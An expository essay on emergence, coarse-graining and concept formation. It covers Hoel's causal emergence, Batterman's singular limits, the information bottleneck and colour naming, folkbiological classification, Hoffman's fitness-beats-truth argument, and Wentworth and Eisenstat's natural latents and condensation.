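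Critics doubt that this reveals any new causes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that even the most orthodox reductionist could accept nearly all of an earlier essay by Hoel, because everyone uses higher-level descriptions to make useful predictions. Dewhurst argues that anyone who changes a coarse state must also change the detailed state beneath it, so the coarse description can't contain extra causal power. He thinks Hoel's original measure identifies real patterns, which help us predict and intervene, but that only our description of the system has changed.

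Hoel replies with the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. Many arrangements of the molecules in the room would have produced that reading, so the exact arrangement was not necessary for it, but the temperature was. This is a good reason to explain the reading by the temperature, but it doesn't show that the temperature does anything beyond what the molecules do. Hoel accepts that a coarse state can be fully reducible to detailed ones.

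The size of the gain also depends on where the detailed description stops. The new score is the effective information divided by its maximum, which is log₂ n for n states. In the system with two groups of four, both descriptions have one bit of effective information, but the maximum is three bits for the states and one for the groups. A physicist would find no emergence if she took the two groups as her basic states, and more emergence if she divided each of the eight states into ten that the system moved between at random. Jansma and Hoel avoid this problem by assuming that the most detailed level is already well defined.

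The microstates of an isolated classical gas never branch or merge, so the detailed description already has the highest possible score. By this measure, pressure and temperature would add nothing, although they obey laws that engineers can use. Hoel acknowledges that emergence disappears in such systems, but argues that almost no scientific model is like this, because real systems are open to outside influences. Even so, the gas shows that a coarse description can be lawful and useful without counting as causally emergent.

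### Rainbows and boiling water

In lumpability and the coarse-graining of automata, the coarse law agrees exactly with the detailed law. In physics, a coarse theory often appears only in a limit, such as when a wavelength approaches zero or the number of molecules approaches infinity. In 2002 the philosopher Robert Batterman argued that many of these limits are singular, meaning that the behavior at the limit differs in kind from the behavior approaching it.

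One of his main examples is the rainbow. A ray of red sunlight that enters a raindrop and reflects once inside it can come out at any angle up to about 42 degrees from the direction opposite the sun. Many rays come out near the maximum angle, and the bright edge where they bunch together is a caustic. If the sun were a single point, ray optics would predict infinite brightness at the edge and darkness just beyond it. In 1838 George Airy used the wave theory of light to calculate a finite brightness, with fainter bands inside the main bow, which people sometimes see.

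If the wavelength were a thousand times shorter relative to the drop, the edge would be about ten times brighter relative to the surrounding light, and the bands about a hundred times narrower. The brightness is finite for every wavelength above zero but grows without limit as the wavelength shrinks, so the wave theory doesn't turn smoothly into ray optics. Batterman concluded that physicists need the ray theory's caustics to explain the wave pattern, even though the ray theory is false. Drops of slightly different shapes produce the same kind of bands, and he thought a complete solution of the wave equation for one drop would not explain why.

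The philosopher Gordon Belot objected in 2005 that the mathematics of rays can be derived from the wave equation, so using it doesn't require a second theory of what light is. Jeremy Butterfield argued more generally in 2011 that emergence is compatible with reduction. He defined emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with what happens at a more detailed level, and reduction as the deduction of one theory from another, so novel behaviour can also be deduced.

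In the standard theory of boiling, the properties of a finite number of molecules change smoothly with temperature, and a perfectly sharp jump from liquid to vapour appears only if the number is infinite. Batterman concluded that the infinite limit is indispensable. Butterfield replied that physicists can deduce the jump by taking the limit, and that a very steep but smooth change already occurs for large finite numbers. A kettle holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so no thermometer could distinguish its steep change from a jump.

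Butterfield seems right that the kettle needs no law beyond those of its molecules, and that the infinite system is only a convenient approximation to it. This also answers the more ambitious readings of the rainbow, since Airy's bands follow from the wave theory at light's actual wavelengths. But as Batterman points out, a deduction can leave something unexplained. A physicist who calculated the behaviour of every molecule in a sample of xenon could obtain the right value of β and still not know why a magnet has the same one. To explain that, she has to show that the differences between xenon and the magnet stop mattering at large scales, which means studying many possible systems, not just her sample.

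## How do an observer's purposes, senses and limits select a grouping?

An observer with limited memory can't use every lawful grouping of a system, so she has to choose. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) turned this choice into a calculation. They wanted to compress data and keep only the relevant part, and argued that "relevant" has no clear meaning until someone names a second variable to predict. For example, an engineer can discard the pitch of a speaker's voice when transcribing a recording, but needs it to identify the speaker.

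### One bit for four animals

Let X be what the observer encounters, T the summary she keeps, and Y what she wants to predict. The best summary is the one that minimises:

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits the summary keeps about X, which is the memory it needs. I(T;Y) is the number of bits it gives about Y. The number β sets how many bits of memory the observer would use to gain one bit of information about Y, and so how much detail is worth keeping. She should put everything in one group if β is zero, and keep every distinction that helps to predict Y if β is very large.

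Suppose a naturalist meets bats, dolphins, sparrows and tuna equally often, and has one bit of memory for each animal, enough to record which of two groups it belongs to. There are three ways to put the animals in pairs:

| Grouping | Bits about "suckles its young" | Bits about "met in the sea" |
|---|---|---|
| bat and dolphin / sparrow and tuna | 1 | 0 |
| dolphin and tuna / bat and sparrow | 0 | 1 |
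| bat and tuna / dolphin and sparrow | 0 | 0 |

To predict whether an animal suckles its young, she should group the bat with the dolphin, but to predict whether she will meet it in the sea, she should group the dolphin with the tuna. Each grouping lets her predict one of these perfectly but is useless for predicting the other. With two bits of memory, she could keep all four animals separate and predict both.

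Her purpose determines which question matters, but the animals determine which grouping answers it. The calculation also doesn't need a measure of similarity to start with. In the best summary, the probability of putting item x in group t is proportional to:

p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

D measures how far the predictions about Y for item x differ from those for group t, and is zero when the predictions are the same. Bats and dolphins therefore count as similar for the first question because its answer is the same for both. The choice of Y supplies the weighting that Watanabe's theorem requires.

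A naturalist with no particular purpose might try to avoid this choice by defining Y as the answers to both questions together. Every row of the table then provides one bit about Y, so she has no basis for preferring one grouping over another. Even grouping bats with tuna provides a bit, because it shows whether the two answers agree.

Her choice matters less if she will face one question at a time and many questions have the same answers. Bats and dolphins both have three small bones in the middle ear and a single bone on each side of the lower jaw, and sparrows and tuna have neither. A naturalist who wants to predict either feature will group the animals the same way as one interested in suckling. This is why Franklin-Hall's categorical bottlenecks can serve inquirers with different aims. The advantage still depends on which questions are likely to come up, and a sailor's questions would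 mostly be about the sea.

### When is a distinction worth remembering?

Real predictions are rarely perfect. Suppose the naturalist meets nine in ten of her dolphins and tuna in the sea, and the rest at aquariums and fish markets. One in ten of her bats and sparrows also turn up at sea, far from land. Her grouping now predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the information it provides falls to:

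1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The grouping still uses one bit of memory, so it is better than having no groups only if 0.53β is more than 1, which requires β to be above about 1.88. Below that, a naturalist who must assign each animal firmly to one group or the other does better without groups.

However, the method also allows soft groupings, which assign the same animal to different groups with different probabilities. If she puts each animal in its usual group 80 per cent of the time and in the other group 20 per cent of the time, she uses only 0.28 bits of memory and gains 0.17 bits of information about where she will meet it. With β at 1.7, this is slightly better than no grouping, while a firm grouping would be worse than none. Soft groupings can be worthwhile whenever β is above about 1.56. A soft grouping can therefore be the best use of a small memory, even if the things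 being grouped differ sharply.

The senses impose a limit whatever the value of β. Suppose the naturalist can see only outlines in fog, and can't tell a dolphin from a tuna or a bat from a sparrow. She can still predict which animals live in the sea, but she has no information about which ones suckle their young, however much memory she has. A summary can't provide more information about Y than the data it summarises, although an instrument that extends her senses could give her better data.

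### Colour names in 110 languages

Colour is a good way to test this theory on real observers, because wavelengths of light vary continuously, with no obvious boundaries. Yet many languages divide colours in similar ways.

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used similar data for English and the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. In their model, a speaker names a chip's colour and a listener uses the word to work out which colour the speaker meant. A language with one colour word has almost no complexity but doesn't help the listener, and the most accurate language possible, with a separate word for every chip, is very complex.

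They estimated how often speakers of each language used each word for each chip, and compared the language's complexity and accuracy with the best possible trade-off between the two. They left fifteen languages out of this comparison because some chips had too few answers. On average, the languages fell short of the best trade-off by only 0.18 bits. The best-fitting β was about 1.03, just above the value of 1 at which a single word for all colours would be best.

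Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether almost any sensible set of colour words would come close to the limit. They made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the circle of hues. In 93 per cent of cases the real language did better than all its variants, and in the rest it did better than most of them. The position of the boundaries therefore matters as well as their number.

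Small increases in β split the model's categories one after another, which also reproduced much of the difference between languages. Agarabi and Dyimini, for example, have similar colour systems with six main categories, but Dyimini has a clear word for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less about how to name it. The model places both languages just after the point where a blue category appears, with Dyimini slightly further along.

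The model wrongly predicts that yellow is one of the earliest categories. The simplest systems in the survey have words for black, white and red, and no dominant yellow. The model also introduces pink later than English does.

### Whose eyes and whose needs?

Zaslavsky and colleagues modelled what people see by placing the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. They assumed that a speaker's impression of each chip is equally blurred in every direction. If the chips had been evenly spaced around a circle and people had needed to mention all of them equally often, shifting the categories around it would have made no difference. The best positions for the categories therefore depend partly on the uneven shape of human colour space.

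A suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same to most people as pure yellow light, but a physicist with a spectrometer can easily tell them apart and could classify them separately. The colour names are efficient for someone who relies on human eyes, but this does not show that they follow divisions in light itself.

The researchers also had to assume how often people need to talk about each colour. They used one set of frequencies for all the languages, although different societies probably have different needs. They estimated these frequencies from the naming data, which could have made the argument circular, so they tested each language with frequencies estimated from other languages. When they instead assumed that every colour was equally important, the average distance from the limit rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits. But the mismatch between the predicted and real categories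 more than doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where zero means identical naming and one means no relation. So the evidence that languages are efficient is stronger than the evidence that efficiency explains where each boundary falls.

Individual speakers can also differ a lot in how they name colours. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that, in a study of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names. Even so, 74 per cent of the groups of tiles that one person called by the same name fell within a single category found in other languages. This suggests that people can draw similar boundaries between colours without sharing a vocabulary, although a group of only a few tiles could easily fall within one category by chance.

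Simulations suggest how languages become efficient. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had neural networks learn colour words from one another and use them to communicate. The combination produced efficient systems similar to human ones, more clearly than learning or communication did alone. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) concluded that this efficiency comes from using separate words and doesn't require human biology.

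These simulations depend partly on human observers. The networks in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, for example, use the same colour space, frequencies and perceptual blur as Zaslavsky and colleagues. The networks' agreement with people can show that the trade-off works in another kind of learner, but not that a learner with different senses would group colours the same way.

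### Three kinds of tree expert

People with the same senses can group things differently if they do different work. In a 1997 study by the psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues, taxonomists, landscapers and parks maintenance workers sorted trees into groups. Taxonomists and maintenance workers mostly sorted the trees by form, though they weighted particular features differently. Landscapers sorted more by how they could use the trees. But when the researchers asked about unfamiliar properties, the landscapers did not simply rely on the groups they had just made. They seem to have had more than one classification and chosen between them according to the task.

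*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes how tree experts who worked in the Chicago area, each with at least ten years' experience, reasoned about disease. In one problem, one new disease affected eastern white pine and weeping willow, and another affected white birch and river birch. The experts had to say which disease would probably affect more other kinds of tree.

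A common strategy is to choose the more varied pair. If a disease can infect both a pine and a willow, it can probably infect many other trees, while one that infects two birches may infect only birches. The researchers measured how varied each pair was from the experts' own sortings. They compared the answers with those of University of Michigan students and Itzaj Maya people in Guatemala, who had answered similar questions about mammals in a study by Alejandro López, Scott Atran and others.

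| Group | Subject | Chose the more varied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | trees | 71% |
| Itzaj Maya | mammals | 35% |
| Maintenance workers | trees | 27% |

Most maintenance workers chose the birches. They often explained that birches catch diseases easily and are widely planted, so a birch disease would have more chances to spread. This answer is reasonable because the spread of a disease depends on those chances as well as on which trees it can infect. Coley and colleagues stress that these problems have no obviously correct answer.

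The results also show that expertise alone doesn't lead experts to the same classification. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both know a great deal about trees, but they reason about them differently. The difference may come from their daily tasks or from their education. The taxonomists and landscapers generally had more formal schooling than the maintenance workers.

Working with a category can also change which members seem good examples of it. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how well 48 trees represented the category "tree". The two groups gave different ratings, and neither simply preferred the trees most similar to all the others. The experts tended to rate tall trees highly. The groups could agree about which things are trees and still disagree about what a tree should be like.

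### Maya hunters and American students

The Itzaj live in the rainforest of Petén, in northern Guatemala, where the men farm and hunt. The researchers asked them and the Michigan students to sort cards with the names of local mammals, and people within each group largely agreed with one another. The students sorted mostly by physical form, especially size. Many Itzaj put monkeys with the kinkajou and the coati, which also climb trees, and separated the otter from its relatives because it lives in water. The two groups' sortings roughly match the two ways the naturalist could group the dolphin.

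The Itzaj used the same ecological knowledge when they reasoned about disease. One participant thought that a disease of rats and mice would spread more easily than one of tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice live close together, while tapirs and squirrels probably caught their disease from something like a bat's bite. But the Itzaj could also reason from variety. When the researchers asked them how to check several bags of corn by looking at two cobs, the Itzaj preferred to take the cobs from different bags.

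People agree much more about which plants and animals deserve their own names. The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that people in traditional societies recognise groups at about the level of "oak" or "trout" because these follow the most obvious gaps between living things. He calls these groups "beacons on the landscape of biological reality" in a passage that Coley and colleagues quote. They usually correspond to a biological genus or species.

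Berlin, Breedlove and Raven studied the plant names of the Tzeltal Maya in southern Mexico. They counted 194 specific kinds of tree, of which 138 came directly under the word for "tree" with no named group in between. In a larger catalogue from 1974, about three-fifths of 471 basic Tzeltal plant names matched exactly one botanical species, and most of the others covered several. The two classifications agree a lot given their different histories, but there is still plenty of room for local interests to influence which differences people name.

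Berlin's argument is most convincing for the plants in one place. A local oak and a local pine differ in many ways, and no intermediate trees grow there. Reasonable clustering methods also agree when the gaps between groups are wide enough. But those gaps can narrow when a botanist adds specimens from other regions, as happened with North American oaks. Agreement among villagers about local trees therefore doesn't settle how to divide a species across a continent.

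Coley and colleagues tested whether people prefer the same level when they make inferences. For example, they told Northwestern University students that all trout had an unfamiliar enzyme and asked how likely it was that all fish had it. They asked the Itzaj similar questions about diseases. Both groups were much more willing to generalise to a category like "trout" or "oak" than to one like "fish" or "tree", and narrowing the category further made little difference. Atran, Estin and colleagues found the same preferred level among Itzaj people and people in Michigan.

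This was surprising because American students know very little about individual species. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had found that students in Berkeley could most readily list features for the categories "tree" and "fish". Coley and colleagues suggest that students expect oaks to have a lot in common even if they can't say what. Names such as "red oak" and "white oak" show that these are kinds of oak, so students may learn from English that "oak" is an important level. Atran and colleagues instead propose that people naturally assume, partly independently of experience, that each such kind has an underlying essence.

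Under either explanation, the students' answers aren't an independent check on the Itzaj's knowledge of the forest, so the agreement is weaker evidence for realism than it first appears.

### Does evolution favour useful perceptions over true ones?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a much more sceptical conclusion from natural selection than Quine did. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, he argues that selection generally favours perceptions tuned to fitness, an animal's chances of survival and reproduction, over equally complex perceptions that are accurate.

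Hoffman compares perception to a computer interface. A blue icon helps someone open a file, but the file isn't blue. Mark et al. (2010) add that a perceptual interface can greatly reduce the information an animal needs, saving time and energy. Hoffman thinks space, time and physical objects are also part of the interface.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs Hoffman's argument with a simple model. An animal must choose one of three pieces of fruit. Each fruit's colour is a number from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black), and its nutritional value follows a bell curve that peaks at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The animal's visual system can send only one of four signals for each fruit. The animal picks the fruit with the highest-ranking signal, or picks at random if there is a tie.

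In this model, a code is accurate if it preserves the order of the colours, so a higher signal always means a blacker fruit. The best accurate code gives the animal an average value of 0.48. The best code of any kind gives 0.67. It uses its top signal for fruit near 0.5 and its lower signals for fruit further away in either direction. Choosing at random would give about 0.38, and knowing every colour exactly would give about 0.69.

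The animal can't tell from the successful code whether a poor fruit is green or black, but the code doesn't misrepresent the fruit. Green and black bananas are both less nutritious in this model, so grouping them together lets the animal make good predictions about food. This is the information bottleneck with nutrition as Y. Another animal, such as a fly that lays its eggs in rotting fruit, would need a different grouping of the same bananas. The model therefore supports the claim that needs select groupings, but not the claim that the groupings correspond to nothing in the world.

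Hoffman also cites an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are similar in colour to a female's wing cases. The beetle's category was projectible while nearly every shiny brown object of the right sort was a female, but it became unreliable once people left bottles on the ground. Martínez mentions a reply by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who suggests that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface but respond to it in the wrong way.

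*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents a more general theorem comparing a strategy based on estimating the true state of the world with one based only on expected payoff. The payoff-based strategy does consistently better, and its advantage depends on the number of possible perceptions.

Suppose a forager finds a mushroom whose appearance gives a 40 per cent chance that it belongs to an edible species and a 30 per cent chance for each of two poisonous ones. Eating an edible mushroom gains 10 points and eating a poisonous one loses 20. The most probable species is edible, so a forager who relied on that guess alone would eat the mushroom. But the expected payoff of eating it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 points, so a forager who considered all three possibilities would leave it alone.

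The example shows that acting on a best guess and ignoring the chance of being wrong can be harmful. The better decision uses the correct probabilities for all three species, so the example doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Evolution could produce an animal that avoids the mushroom without calculating anything, but its behaviour would still depend on how often such mushrooms are poisonous.

### The bark beetle's nose

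Martínez mainly objects that Hoffman's animals rely on a single cue that completely determines how useful something is. Many real animals have to combine cues. Some bark beetles, for example, choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark, and neither is enough alone.

He changes the model so that the best level of a smell is 0.2 for trees with dark bark and 0.8 for trees with light bark. The two kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind a tree has. The part of the beetle that detects the smell still has only four signals and gets no information about the bark's colour.

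If the beetle's signals follow the usefulness of the smell on only one kind of bark, the average value is 0.40. If they follow its usefulness on both, the average is only 0.44, because the top signal then covers smells that are excellent on one kind of bark and nearly worthless on the other. The best result Martínez reports is 0.66, for signals that preserve the order of the smells, so that the beetle can choose the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark. This accurate code does better when the best smell levels for the two kinds of bark are more than about one standard deviation apart. When they are closer, the bark colour makes little difference and Hoffman's kind of code does better.

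However, this comparison seems to change both the signals and how the beetle responds to them. With the order-preserving signals, the beetle uses the colour of the bark to decide how to respond. With the others, it appears to choose the highest signal regardless of the bark. Bark colour can also be useful with a code that doesn't preserve the order of the smells. For example, a code could rank smells by how close they are to 0.8, and the beetle could choose the highest signal on light bark and the lowest on dark bark. This works because smells far from 0.8 tend to be near 0.2. With boundaries at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from 0.8, the average value is about 0.64.

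Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the cues, and strict accuracy in Martínez's sense adds little in this example. His broader point still seems right. The beetle has to be able to use the smell signals in more than one way, so they can't carry only information about how good a tree is. With more kinds of bark, each with its own best smell, more of the differences between smells would matter to some decision, and a code that ignored them would do worse. Angelucci et al. similarly find, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, that at least partly accurate perception is more successful in changing environments.

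The same thing happens to the naturalist when she needs to answer questions about both suckling and the sea. She could safely confuse the two animals in each group if she had only one of these questions to answer. When she has both, confusing any two animals can lead to a wrong answer, so she will end up distinguishing all four if she has enough memory. But this applies only to distinctions that her senses can detect and that affect her answers. A beetle that must choose among many kinds of tree may come to represent smell quite accurately and still have no use for the number of protons in an atom.

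## When can two learners translate each other's concepts?

Two learners can draw the same distinctions but explain them differently. In 1975 Quine discussed this problem for whole systems of science. Two systems could make the same testable predictions while positing quite different things behind the observations.

Suppose, for example, that Alice and Bob are now forecasters for the two rainy towns, whose weather agrees on nine days in ten. Alice explains the agreement by a regional weather system, which is wet or dry with equal chances and which each town independently follows with a probability of 0.947. Bob thinks there is no regional system, and that the second town simply copies the first with a probability of 0.9. Their models give the same probability to every combination of weather in the two towns, so no record of rainfall, however long, could distinguish them. But nothing in Bob's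 model matches Alice's regional system. If he used the first town's weather as a stand-in for it, he would be wrong on about one day in nineteen.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

People seem to translate each other's concepts better than Alice and Bob do. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the likely meanings before they hear it. It presents this, along with similarities between trained neural networks, as evidence that learners usually arrive at much the same concepts.

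John Wentworth had earlier proposed a general explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that some small summaries of the world are useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of learners will find and use them.

The theorems offered in support of the hypothesis establish neither claim. They show what follows if a concept meets certain conditions, but not that any interesting concept meets those conditions. They also concern whether we can work out one learner's concepts from another's, which is possible even if the two learners prefer different concepts.

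### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners who assign the same probabilities to some observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each learner also has a latent variable that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. The theorems use two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

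A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the molecular details of two chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent.

In the eight-state system, which moves at random within one of two groups and never leaves it, the group is an exact natural latent. We can tell the group from either the present state or the next one, and once we know the group, the present state gives no further information about the next. This condition is stricter than requiring the groups to follow a law of their own. The two groups in the four-state lumpable chain also follow such a law, but states 1 and 2 have different probabilities of moving to particular states, so the present state still gives information about the next one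 even when we know the group.

The main theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them, then M determines R. R can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Once we know M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two ways of working out R must give independent results. But the results always agree. Two independent coins can always match only if each always lands on the same side. In the same way, once we know M, R can have only one value.

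Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator because it explains how the observables are related, so it determines Alice's. It may also contain much more than hers. For example, Bob could explain the agreement between two halves of a jar by listing every molecule in the left half, and Alice's temperature would follow from his list. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and they express the same information in different forms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

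Naturality is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. He could use X₁ itself, because once we know X₁, X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. (Her latent also has to be a mediator from the start. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which every latent determines trivially.)

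This second result is strong partly because Bob has so much freedom. Few learners would use a copy of half their data as an explanation. If we excluded such explanations, Alice might be able to guarantee a translation for some concepts that aren't natural latents.

### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the redundancy error by the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one observable, and the mediation error by how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent once we know M. The uncertainty about R that remains once we know M is then at most:

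mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails comes up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. At the start, she considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bias is the mediator M. Once we know it, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. R is the majority outcome in the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second usually reveals it too, since a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time will almost certainly give a majority of heads in both batches. The second batch leaves real doubt about R only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. The uncertainty is then up to one bit, so the average should be roughly 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058.

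The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about the majority, once the bias is known, to about 0.12 bits. The factor of two allows for errors in both batches, but the first batch here has none, so a more careful proof lowers the limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The size of the batches matters a great deal:

| Flips in each batch | Redundancy error | Limit from the theorem | Actual uncertainty |
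|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 1.84 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 100 | 0.18 bits | 0.37 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.058 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.018 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.01 bits |

The theorem is useless for single flips, because a limit of 1.84 bits doesn't constrain a variable that contains only one bit. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die. If we treat each roll as a separate observable, the errors are large, but if we treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, the bias is approximately a natural latent.

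The chunks of gas also have to be large enough. In the jar of nitrogen, a cube one micrometre wide contains about 25 million molecules, and their average kinetic energy gives the temperature to within about 0.05 K. A cube ten nanometres wide contains only about 25 molecules, so an estimate from it would typically be wrong by about 50 K. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent for the large cubes but not for the small ones.

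### What the learners must already share

The learners must agree on how to divide the world into observables, as well as on how large the observables are. Suppose a newspaper prints identical copies in two cities. The text of the day's edition is a natural latent, since you can read it from either copy. But another learner could describe the same two copies as "the first copy" and "the list of differences between the copies". The list is always blank, so the two variables share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant. The same kind of change of variables made the link between the two towns' weather disappear.

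Wentworth and Lorell usually think of the observables as separated in space or time, although their proofs don't require it. That separation is a good reason to treat the two copies as the parts, because a reader can pick up one without having seen the other but must see both to list their differences. It gives less guidance about how to divide an economy or a conversation.

A natural latent may not exist. All four combinations of weather in the two towns happen on some days, so any variable that we could read with certainty from either town would have to be the same every day, and couldn't explain why the towns usually agree. Approximate answers aren't much better. "Rain in the first town" is a perfect mediator, but knowing the second town's weather still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half of the original uncertainty.

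Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have records from fifty towns in the east and fifty in the west, and that each town independently follows the regional system with probability 0.947. The records from either half of the region are now enough to identify the system almost with certainty. Bob can no longer explain the agreement between east and west without a latent variable that determines whether Alice's system is wet or dry, though he may call it something else.

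Psychologists have a similar problem when they explain test scores by an underlying ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) notes that there are more underlying factors and errors than measurements, so the measurements can't determine all their values. Suppose ability and random error contribute equally to the variation in each score. With four tests, two different ability variables could fit the scores equally well and have a correlation of only 0.6. With 99 tests, the correlation would be at least 0.98. Adding the right sort of observations can therefore remove most of Quine's problem in a particular case, though not in general.

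Agreement on predictions is probably the most restrictive assumption. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the observables in question, but the theorem is less robust to small disagreements about probabilities than to small errors in mediation and redundancy. Wentworth acknowledges that it can fail when their probabilities differ slightly. A version based on program lengths avoids some of this difficulty. The limitation matters because people who want to translate the concepts of an AI system or a future scientific theory often expect that system or theory to predict better than they do.

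Continuous quantities pose a further difficulty. No finite number of flips reveals a coin's exact bias, so the example uses the majority for R. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser form of redundancy, which requires only that each observable adds no information about the latent once we know the others. They announced a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent exists in this looser sense, one also exists in the stricter sense, but the proof had a fatal flaw.

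### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share, but most things also have features that only some of their parts share. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation also covers these partly shared features. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which makes a description as short as possible but mixes everything together. Condensation sorts the information so that someone can answer a typical question by looking up a small part of it.

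Suppose a friend sends three postcards from a holiday, which is equally likely to be by the sea or in the mountains. Each place has two possible pictures, and each card is equally likely to show either one. The place carries one bit of information and each choice of picture carries another, so the three cards together contain four bits.

A librarian stores this information in notebooks and labels each notebook with the cards it concerns. When a visitor asks about some of the cards, a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The fewer bits the clerk has to fetch, the better the system, but the average can't be lower than the entropy of the answer.

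| Notebooks | One card | Two cards | Three cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| One for each card | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| One for the place, one for each choice of picture | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |

A single notebook is as short as possible, but anyone who asks about one card has to read about the others too. Separate notebooks each repeat the place. The third arrangement requires the least possible reading for every question, which Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. If two of the cards also had the same stamp, the librarian could add a notebook labelled with only those two.

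Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same variables are both perfect, then for any group of those variables, all the latents in one condensation that concern at least that group together determine the corresponding latents in the other. A second librarian could write "beach" or "altitude zero" instead of "sea", but her notebooks about all three cards would have to contain the same bit. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the agreement is approximate, and the theorem limits the error.

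A condensation is perfect only if we can recover each latent from any single variable it concerns, and the latents depend on one another only through latents that concern more variables. These conditions extend redundancy and mediation to a whole hierarchy of latents. The place is a natural latent for the three cards. Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

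Some data have no perfect condensation. Take two fair coins and a third variable, "the coins match". Any two of these variables are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another, and there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. But if the variables are stored separately, a question about all three takes three bits to answer, when two would be enough. As in the tie between the flipping bits, there is no reason to prefer one pair of these variables over another.

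The two learners also have to start with the same less abstract concepts, because condensation, like the theory of natural latents, derives agreement about abstract concepts from agreement about less abstract ones. Condensation doesn't count the work of decoding stored information, and it provides a way to score how information is organized but no method for finding a good organization. Eisenstat regards his aims as more modest than Wentworth's. He wants to explain what different agents can have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world.

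### How much agreement is enough?

In 2026 Eisenstat described a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, for cases like the biased coin, where no single observation reveals the latent but a large enough group of them does. It also limits the number of latents and requires them to be nearly independent of one another except through what they share. How closely two such condensations correspond depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that different latents concern sufficiently different sets of variables:

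- If both are well separated, each shared latent in one corresponds to a single latent in the other.
- If only one is well separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other.
- If neither is, a small number of latents in one still determine each latent in the other.

A random walk shows why the weakest of these may be the best we can hope for. Suppose a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. One observer summarises the walk by recording the position at step 500, and another by recording it at steps 400 and 600. Neither has recorded what the other has, but the second can estimate the position at step 500 by averaging her two figures. Her typical error would be about 7 steps, compared with about 22 without any records.

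Nothing in the walk makes step 500 a better place to record than step 400, so neither observer has found a natural division, but they can still translate each other's summaries fairly well. Eisenstat asks whether the same is true of two renormalisation schemes for a magnet near its critical temperature, where patches of matching spins occur at every size. Nobody has worked out what his theorem implies for that case.

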